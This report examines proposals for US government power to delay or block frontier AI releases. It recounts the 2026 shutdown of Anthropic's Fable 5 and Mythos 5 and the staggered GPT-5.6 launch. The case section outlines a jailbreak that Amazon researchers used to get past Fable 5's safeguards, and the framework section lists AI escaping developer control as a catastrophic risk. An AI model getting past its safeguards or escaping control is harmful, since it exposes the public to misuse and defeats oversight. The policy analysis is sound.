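# Government power to delay or block AI model releases: a public regulator or licensed private evaluators, and protection against political favouritism

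## What it means to block a release, and who could decide

Blocking power is a public body's legal authority to forbid, postpone, restrict or reverse the release of an AI model. Several US proposals from 2025 and 2026 would create this power for models that could cause mass death or very large damage. The proposals differ on who should examine the models. Some would use a government agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, while others would use private evaluators that the government licenses and inspects. They also differ on how to keep officials from using the power to reward friends and punish critics. Concern about such abuse grew in June 2026, when a federal export control directive led the AI company Anthropic to shut off two of its models.

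### Models and how companies release them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that runs chatbots and coding agents. A law has to define which models it covers before anyone has fully measured what they can do, so US bills usually go by the amount of computation used in training, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP plus $100 million of training spending in the past year. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets it at 10^25 FLOP but covers only companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Both organisations treat the FLOP count as a stopgap, because developers keep learning to achieve the same capability with less computation.

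Training produces a model's weights, which *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines as the numerical parameters that scale the signals passing between neurons in the network. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, which allows it to add filters, close accounts or switch the model off. It can also limit this access to a short list of customers, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Mythos, a model able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities (Ball and Frazier, *Kicking the Tires*, 2026). Or it can post the weights for anyone to download.

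A company cannot take back model weights once people have downloaded them. It can delete its own copy, but it has no access to the copies on other people's machines, and their owners can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A recall order would fail for the same reason, so a regulator can act effectively on downloadable weights only before release. If the model runs on company servers, the regulator can still act after release, though it cannot undo what users have already done. If someone steals the weights, those copies are also beyond the company's control.

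Some proposals also cover a company's internal use of a model. ARI counts internal use as deployment, arguing that a model can cross a dangerous threshold in the laboratory well before its public release.

### The ladder of powers

The mildest public power is compulsory disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework but leaves outside auditing optional. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring third-party evaluation, but it contains no shutdown clause, according to CSIS. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's 2026 proposal for federal law also cannot block deployment.

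Under ARI's blueprint, a senior official could delay a release by emergency order. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Requiring approval before release is a stronger power. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting of the most powerful models, with no release for a model that fails. Other powers would apply after release. ARI would let the government recall a model from service, and Anthropic's framework would allow limits on models already in use in extreme cases.

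The step from delay to approval is bigger than it looks, because it changes what happens when the government does nothing. Under a power to delay, the model goes out unless an official acts. Under an approval rule it stays in until an official acts. An understaffed agency therefore makes a delay power feeble and an approval rule severe. The difference matters for political abuse too: an official who wants to hurt a company under an approval rule can simply let the file sit, which leaves no signed decision to challenge, while a stop order at least has an author and a date. (A statutory deadline, with release by default once it passes, would close much of this gap.)

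### Four jobs

Any regime that goes beyond disclosure has to assign four jobs: setting the standard, testing the model against it, deciding what follows from the result, and hearing appeals.

| Job | Public regulator | Licensed private evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Government agency | Government agency |
| Testing the model | The agency's own staff | Private bodies under government licence |
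| Deciding | Agency or senior official | Agency or senior official |
| Hearing appeals | Courts | Courts |

The table is simplified, but its two columns differ in one row, which is roughly where the dispute lies. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats an FAA-style agency and a set of authorised private organisations as interchangeable ways to test models, and gives the government the power to block in either case. He calls the private version a "regulatory markets" approach, in which government sets the required outcome and competing private bodies secure it. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, calls the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model.

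One complication is that test results can partly determine the decision. Anthropic's optional safeguards include a rule of limited discretion, under which the agency could not act on its own view of the risk. It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that the model poses a significant risk. If a competent evaluator found no such risk, the agency would have little power to block the release. ARI instead divides the testing between private bodies and the government. Private bodies may eventually check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but in every phase the government judges whether the framework is good enough.

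The argument over who tests models has also been combined with the argument over how much power there should be over their release. Sexton observes that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the draft bill that preceded it requires anyone, public or private, to decide beforehand whether a model should be released. Comparing either bill with an FAA-style proposal therefore means comparing different levels of power as well as different kinds of tester.

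The US government already has its own tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The proposals predate that change and call it CAISI. CAISI tests models by agreement with developers and has no power to block a release. Developers give it models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that its staff can see the models' full capability. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

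CAISI would also be a small base for a public regulator. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Sexton puts it at $15 million and wants at least $100 million. The same story reports that the centre had no permanent head in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the reporter that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

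### For and against a gate

The argument for letting someone outside the company block a release is that some harm is irreversible. If a model helps someone make a pathogen that kills a million people, no fine or lawsuit could undo the harm, and no company could pay the damages. The developer takes the revenue from an early release, while strangers bear most of the catastrophic risk. If no one else can block a release, the developer also judges the safety of its own model. Anthropic writes that "self-assessment is not enough," though it is one of the companies that would be tested. ARI adds that developers can now revise their own safety commitments at will.

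The need to give defenders time to prepare is also a good argument for delaying a release, but a weaker one for a permanent veto. Ball and Frazier note that laboratories increasingly understand what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse. They cite a British government test in which Mythos carried out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. But they propose only a voluntary test window of two or three weeks, and doubt that the president has authority to compel one.

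Opponents argue that regulators would be too slow. Developers ship new frontier models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. Each month of delay also withholds a model's benefits, including from defenders who would use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Opponents also doubt that regulators would know enough. Amodei explains this objection by drawing on Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well, and on the "Collingridge dilemma", which holds that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until they are hard to manage. For both reasons he thought binding rules were premature in 2023 and 2024, but he changed his mind once models such as Mythos had made the risks concrete.

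The remaining objections concern the regulator's motives. An agency that depends on the industry for expertise may adopt the industry's views, or write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. It may also serve the politicians above it. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects a licensing agency to produce capture, politicisation and legal uncertainty, and sees a particular danger of retaliation because AI models generate speech. Yet Londoño judges the informal process of 2026 worse than formal licensing, since a statute would at least provide public reasons and a right of appeal. Sexton, on the other side of the debate, says that a standing government veto "is already the status quo."

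If officials can already stop a release with tools that Congress made for other purposes, the realistic alternative to a law on blocking releases may be improvised use of those tools. Better design can also partly answer some of the objections to such a law. Deadlines limit delay, and officials can test for a named capability more easily than they can judge whether a model is "safe" in general. Political abuse is harder to prevent through design, because officials can abuse even a well-designed test.

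### Favouritism, error and capture

Political favouritism here means treating developers differently, whether to reward or punish them, for reasons unrelated to risk. Anthropic's framework has a usable rule against this, under which no developer may gain or lose "on grounds unrelated to the model's evaluation record" or its dangerous capabilities. As a rough test, if the same results from a different company would have led to a different decision, something other than risk influenced the decision.

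Error passes that test, because an official who misreads an evaluation and holds back a harmless model would have done the same to any developer with the same results. Capture by industry often passes it too, since an agency that has grown too close to the companies it oversees may be lenient to all of them. The categories can overlap, as when one company persuades an official to move against a rival, but they are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. Error calls for better science and a quick appeal, capture for rules on money and career moves, and favouritism for equal-treatment duties, published reasons and some distance between the decision and the president's staff.

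If the government doesn't publish its reasons for an order, outsiders can rarely tell from a single case whether the order reflects a sincere judgment of risk, a mistake or a grudge. Anthropic's Fable 5 was one of the models withdrawn in June 2026. Sexton asks whether a similar warning about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the memo rates as similar in capability, would have brought a similar order, but nobody outside the government can say.

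### Licensing proposals from 2023 to 2025

The idea of an AI licence reached Congress on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked him for specific reforms, and Altman proposed three: a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence, tests that a model must pass before deployment, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). His answer combined a public regulator with outside evaluators, which are presented as alternatives in later proposals. He told another senator that he wanted the scheme for much more powerful future systems, not for the models that existed then.

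Among the other witnesses, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked for a safety review like the FDA's and a monitoring agency that could recall products. But Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Six days after the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury, OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems and restrict their deployment.

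Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chair and ranking member, announced a bipartisan framework on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The text, in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), is about a page long. It proposes an independent oversight body that would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The body could audit applicants, and licence holders would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body's staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules, to limit capture by industry and the revolving door. The licensing section has no safeguard against pressure from politicians apart from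 the word "independent".

None of this became a licensing law. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to require AI model testing by executive order in 2023, and President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS found that newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all left out the shutdown requirement. In May 2025 Altman testified in the Senate again, this time about innovation, and Fortune (2025) described his testimony as "worlds away" from his earlier appearance.

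In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of advanced AI systems to submit them for tests of weaponisation and loss of control before deployment, and would penalise those who refuse (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). The Department of Energy would run the tests, and its secretary would also develop a permanent evaluation framework (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

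### What evidence there is

No country's record can settle which design works best for frontier AI, so the evidence is mostly indirect. The events of 2026 show how US officials behave without a statute to guide them, though one episode is weak evidence of their motives. Bills and company frameworks establish what officials could lawfully do, but not what they would do. Economic theory and field experiments inform the choice of tester by isolating how an evaluator's findings change with who pays and who assigns the work, though usually in settings far from AI. The histories of aviation, medical devices and financial auditing cover decades of real delegation, including its failures, but the tests in those industries were more mature.

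Detecting favouritism calls for statistical studies of official approvals, which can reveal a pattern across thousands of decisions that no single case would show, provided the researchers can account for real differences in merit. The work of today's AI evaluators bears on the more basic question of whether anyone can yet test models well enough to justify a veto. Court rulings determine how much protection remains once the government invokes national security.

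## Case report: how the US government controlled releases in 2026

### From Mythos to a White House debate

The sequence started in April 2026, when Anthropic limited its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had comparable tools.

By early May the White House was weighing an executive order to give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, which drew on New York Times reporting. The options ranged from a formal government review to giving officials early access to each model without the power to block it. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans. According to Axios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos, so the White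 House was no longer thinking about a single company.

Officials then argued for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft that failed in May gave the government up to 90 days with a model before anyone else received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed 30. David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, made sure the order avoided a licensing regime, which he thought would let the biggest laboratories capture their regulator, according to Axios' *Scoop* (12 June 2026).

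### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 deals with new models, and only with their ability to attack or defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark, which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" under which a developer could

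- ask whether a model in development falls into that category,
- give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and
- choose those partners together with officials.

The 30 days come before the limited release to partners, so the wait before a public launch could be longer. The order has no deadline for that later stage.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to an essay in Just Security, the president could not have created such a requirement without a statute. But the disclaimer applies only to Section 3. Section 5 preserves any authority that agencies already have by law, and it denies everyone an enforceable right under the order. A department with statutory power over a model could therefore still use it, and a developer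 that had complied fully with the framework could not sue under the order to make the government meet its own commitments.

In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model or provide new funding, and that it would not cover developers who declined to take part.

### The directive of 12 June

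Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, for the public, had heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. According to a person close to the company, the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and had approved its deployment (Reuters, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

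Within three days, researchers at Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service and also builds its own models, reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes what followed as a 24-hour scramble.

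At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign nationals on its own staff. Lutnick wrote that the requirement would hold "until further notice" (Bloomberg, carried in News Times 2026) and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

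**The legal basis.** The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company privately that certain exports now need a licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but never one of this breadth. Lutnick relied on two provisions:

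- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used before;
- a regulation that allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The regulation fits the order badly because it applies to named countries, while the order covered every foreign person. More fundamentally, using a model on an American server may not count as receiving an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS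 power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

The department would probably reply that access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds this reply weak. The export rules already exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though an engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it. By the essay's logic, if the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't bring object code under the rule, the possibility of distillation shouldn't bring access to a model under it either.

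**The reasons.** The government did not publish the letter. The public learned of its contents when Reuters saw a copy three days after the shutdown and Bloomberg printed it a day later. Lutnick's stated concern was diversion to foreign military intelligence. The actual trigger seems to have been the jailbreak, which the public learned about from Anthropic and unnamed officials. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially a request to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

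Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave a fuller defence to a House committee in July. He said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When pressed on whether BIS had done that analysis, he said that CAISI was responsible for assessments. He also confirmed that the directive had not gone through interagency review, and said that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications.

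Officials told Axios that they first asked Anthropic to pause the models but failed to persuade it. A source close to the company told Reuters that the government first contacted it on the Friday itself. Both accounts may be true, in which case Anthropic had some hours, perhaps a day, to answer a finding it had only partly seen. It got a much fuller hearing once the models were off. Its technical staff met officials almost daily, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined one of the meetings. Those talks were private and did not include Anthropic's customers.

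**The effect on users.** The directive restricted foreigners' access, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide. This withdrew a product that, by Anthropic's count, had gone out to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed available. Security teams that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws also lost access. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down.

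**The conditions for lifting it.** On the first day, an official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could do nothing to meet that condition. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick gave a different reason for allowing Mythos 5 to return. He determined that appropriate safeguards were in place and allowed the model to go to a list of approved organisations, which he could change "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, this time in a public post, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, after about 18 days.

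In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. No official had said in advance how much of this would be enough.

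The shutdown may not have improved safety much. Anthropic tested eight other models, including GPT-5.5 and some much weaker ones, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration that Fable 5 had produced for Amazon. If that is right, an attacker could have used another model to do the same work throughout those 18 days. However, Anthropic ran the test itself and has an obvious interest in the result. On 12 June the company described minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it did not acknowledge the exploit code until 30 June. According to its 30 June account, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong. That view is hard to reconcile with an emergency, unless CAISI reached it after the order was issued.

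### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 in late June. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

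The limited release began on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) puts it more mildly, saying that the company has shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI also argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from network defenders and others.

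CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source told reporters on 7 July that the administration had given the "green light". The public launch followed on 9 July. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing rest entirely with the companies.

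The official was legally correct, since no order or licence requirement prevented OpenAI from releasing the model, but OpenAI still held it back until officials were satisfied, as it would have under an approval rule. Kessler made the link explicit in his July testimony to Congress, saying that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order. However, fear of being treated like Anthropic cannot be the whole reason OpenAI agreed, because it had been working with the administration on the release since before 12 June.

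Sam Altman said afterwards that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He did not say what they were, so outsiders cannot judge whether they made the model safer. In the same interview, he complained of inaccuracies in reports that OpenAI had offered the government a 5 per cent stake in the company. Whether or not those reports are true, outsiders cannot rule out that sort of bargain when the process has no written terms.

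### The two cases against a checklist

Lawyers and critics of both episodes keep returning to the same few protections. Neither company had many of them.

| Protection | Directive of 12 June | GPT-5.6 request |
|---|---|---|
| Public criteria | Absent | Absent |
| Written reasons | Partial: a private letter with legal grounds but no technical finding | Absent |
| Notice | Hours | Partial: talks with officials before launch |
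| Equal treatment | No rule requiring it | No rule requiring it |
| Time limit | Absent | Absent |
| Appeal | Private negotiation, and a customer's lawsuit | No official decision to appeal against |

The lack of criteria probably did the most damage, because the other protections depend on having them. A company that does not know what the test was cannot contest a finding or show that officials treated a rival more leniently. Londoño adds that the White House had never mentioned using export controls for this purpose, so even a careful developer could not have planned for them.

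The informal request was surely gentler for OpenAI than the directive would have been, but it was worse on written reasons and appeal. Anthropic had a signed letter with statutory citations, which lawyers could scrutinise and a customer could challenge within eleven days. OpenAI's customers had only a request that the White House said was not binding.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

The suspicion stems from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, a label over which the courts have since divided. Rasser recounts that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". Three months later, on a Friday evening, another department took the company's best products off the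 market, using a power for the first time and without consulting other agencies. If Anthropic's tests are right, GPT-5.5 could also reproduce the behaviour in the Amazon report, but OpenAI received no such letter about it.

Each of these facts also has a possible innocent explanation. The complaint came from Amazon, and the order came from Commerce, which was not involved in the Pentagon's quarrel. Relations with Anthropic had also been improving. In May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass the Pentagon's designation and adopt new Anthropic models. Officials who had just received an alarming report, and had no procedure for handling one, might well use an unsuitable regulation and skip the consultation. They may not have known on 12 June that other models could do the same thing. They also said that they had asked Anthropic to pause and that it had refused.

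The best evidence against political favouritism is the government's treatment of GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that this was how it handled models of that calibre. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration than Anthropic was, and still had to hold its model back. But the two cases are only loosely comparable, because OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after launch. The request also came two weeks after that order, when officials had already been accused of singling out one company and had a reason to look even-handed.

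No company on good terms with the White House has launched a model of the same power, drawn the same report from a rival and declined to pause, so there is no comparison that would settle the matter. In the same week, Anthropic was the first company to put a model of this class on general sale, was the subject of an outside complaint, was by the officials' account unwilling to pause, and was in a feud with the Pentagon. Any of these could have tipped the decision, and one case is not enough to show which did. The motives may also have been mixed, since an official can sincerely fear a model and still act faster because he dislikes its maker.

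The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is as hostile to the administration as any account of the affair, but even it concedes that the action may have been legitimate, or that another administration might have done the same. It argues that the record of retaliation leaves little reason to give officials the benefit of the doubt. That is a good argument for making officials explain their decision, but it doesn't establish why they acted. Rasser sets motive aside. In his view, the government took one technology company's word over another's without a trusted way to check either, and this would have been a failure even if the technical case was sound.

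If CAISI wrote an internal assessment before 5:21 pm on 12 June, its date and contents would show whether officials had a technical basis for the order. Internal messages about whether to treat GPT-5.5 the same way would be even more informative.

### From July to December

By midsummer, people across the political spectrum were calling the result a licensing system. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it "de facto involuntary licensing" on 26 June, and the progressive Center for American Progress and the libertarian Londoño reached much the same conclusion. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government now makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

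The White House was meanwhile considering a more formal system. Bloomberg reported on 17 July that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, was reviewing a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026). It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. The plan's backers hoped to satisfy both banks worried about cyberattacks and technology companies that found the government's approach inconsistent. The plan falls between the two designs that Congress is debating, because the regulator would be private, like licensed evaluators, but there would be only one, as with a public regulator. Having only one would prevent evaluator shopping, in which a developer picks the most lenient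 evaluator, but it would also remove competition among evaluators.

The White House says it finished the executive order's framework by the 1 August deadline, but it did not publish the text. Allen (2026), writing for the advocacy group Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says the framework applies to certain models whose developers do not release their code. If so, it leaves out models that anyone can download, which no later order can recall.

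Protect Democracy had asked for the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the two White House offices that had approached OpenAI. It also asked the court for a preliminary injunction, because an ordinary records case can take years and companies were already releasing models under the framework.

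Secrecy could hide favouritism among customers as well as developers, because the order gives officials a part in choosing who receives a model early. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while rejecting the Democratic one, or officials secretly demanding changes to what a model says as a condition of release. There is no evidence that either has happened, but both would be hard to detect because the list of partners and the terms of release are secret. The Center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The FRONTIER Act is one early attempt at such legislation.

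In October Adam Conner, who wrote the centre's article, found in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would affect Britain's testers, who had helped to examine Fable 5 before its launch. By late October a task force under Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, was shaping the government's relationship with developers, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework.

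## Proposals for a public regulator

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal law in early June 2026, before officials had intervened in either company's releases. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June, and Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. In an essay released with the framework, Dario Amodei called for a government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic on 12 June.

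The two plans differ mainly over whether the government could veto a release. Anthropic would let a government agency stop a developer's releases on listed grounds. OpenAI would make government testing compulsory but leave the release decision to the developer. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the Senate falls between them. The European Union's AI Act, the only one of the four that is law, includes a power to recall models.

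| | Who tests | Official power over release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an outside evaluator | Ban on further releases; limits on released models in extreme cases | The model goes out |
| OpenAI's plan | CAISI | None | The model goes out after a deadline |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Ban on release by developers that do not cooperate | The model goes out if the developer has cooperated |
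| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The model stays on the market |

### Whom Anthropic's framework covers

The framework covers only developers that exceed 10^25 FLOP in training and either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Since 10^25 FLOP is only a tenth of ARI's threshold, the financial criteria mostly determine which developers are covered. A small company that learned to train a dangerous model cheaply would not be covered, even if it released the weights publicly. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capability may make sense later, and proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year.

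The obligations focus on four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that escape their developers' control, and AI-driven research that could speed up any of those three. OpenAI's list also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A short list gives some protection against political abuse, because none of the listed risks covers officials' complaints about a model's answers on the president or its developer's refusal of a military contract.

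Developers would have to publish a safety framework, a risk report every six months, and a system card (an account of a model's tests and capabilities) whenever they release a significantly more capable model. They would have to report serious incidents to the agency within 15 days. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to begin regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, work with the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's estimate of each risk.

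### When the agency could act

In Anthropic's main design for a blocking power, the agency reads these documents and looks for one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published a required document or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found that the models as deployed pose a significant risk of catastrophe in one of the four categories, even with their safeguards running.

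If the regulator finds a violation, it can fine the developer for deploying models with inadequately controlled risks. It can also bar the developer from releasing more covered models until it corrects the violation. In extreme cases, the regulator can restrict the use of models already released.

Anthropic's framework is looser than Amodei's comparison with the FAA suggests. The FAA must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, but the framework does not require an outside evaluation before a particular model is released. The developer publishes the system card with the model, and the evaluator reviews the developer's latest six-monthly report. A dangerous model could be on sale for months before an evaluator objected, and the ordinary ban would then stop only the developer's next model. To act against the model already on sale, the agency would have to show that the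 case was extreme. Even that action would come too late if the developer had posted the weights, because others could keep using their copies.

The threat could still be a strong deterrent, because a bad finding about a developer's current model that held up its next one would be very expensive. Anthropic describes the aim as a way to "block or deter" unsafe deployment, and as written the proposal would work more by deterring than by blocking.

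### What the safeguards cost

In his June essay, Amodei treats protection against political favouritism as a necessary part of any blocking power. The framework instead offers three safeguards as options, which lawmakers can choose from and combine.

**Court enforcement.** To impose a remedy, the agency would have to sue the developer and persuade a judge. An official with a grudge would then have to put evidence on a court record, where the company could answer it. But a dangerous model may stay in use while the case proceeds. Anthropic would therefore allow fast-tracked lawsuits, or provisional remedies against imminent catastrophe, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. The provisional remedies would be the easiest to abuse. Fable 5 was off the market for about 18 days in June, so an order lasting only a few weeks could do a company the same damage.

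**Limited discretion.** This rule would confine the agency to the four violations. If a developer had filed every document and a qualified evaluator with proper access found no significant risk, the agency could not act, even if its own scientists disagreed or intelligence officers had seen a foreign group using the model to plan an attack. The fourth violation also counts a finding by the developer, but a developer that thought its own model catastrophically dangerous would seldom release it, so in practice the agency's power to act in such cases would depend on the outside evaluator's finding.

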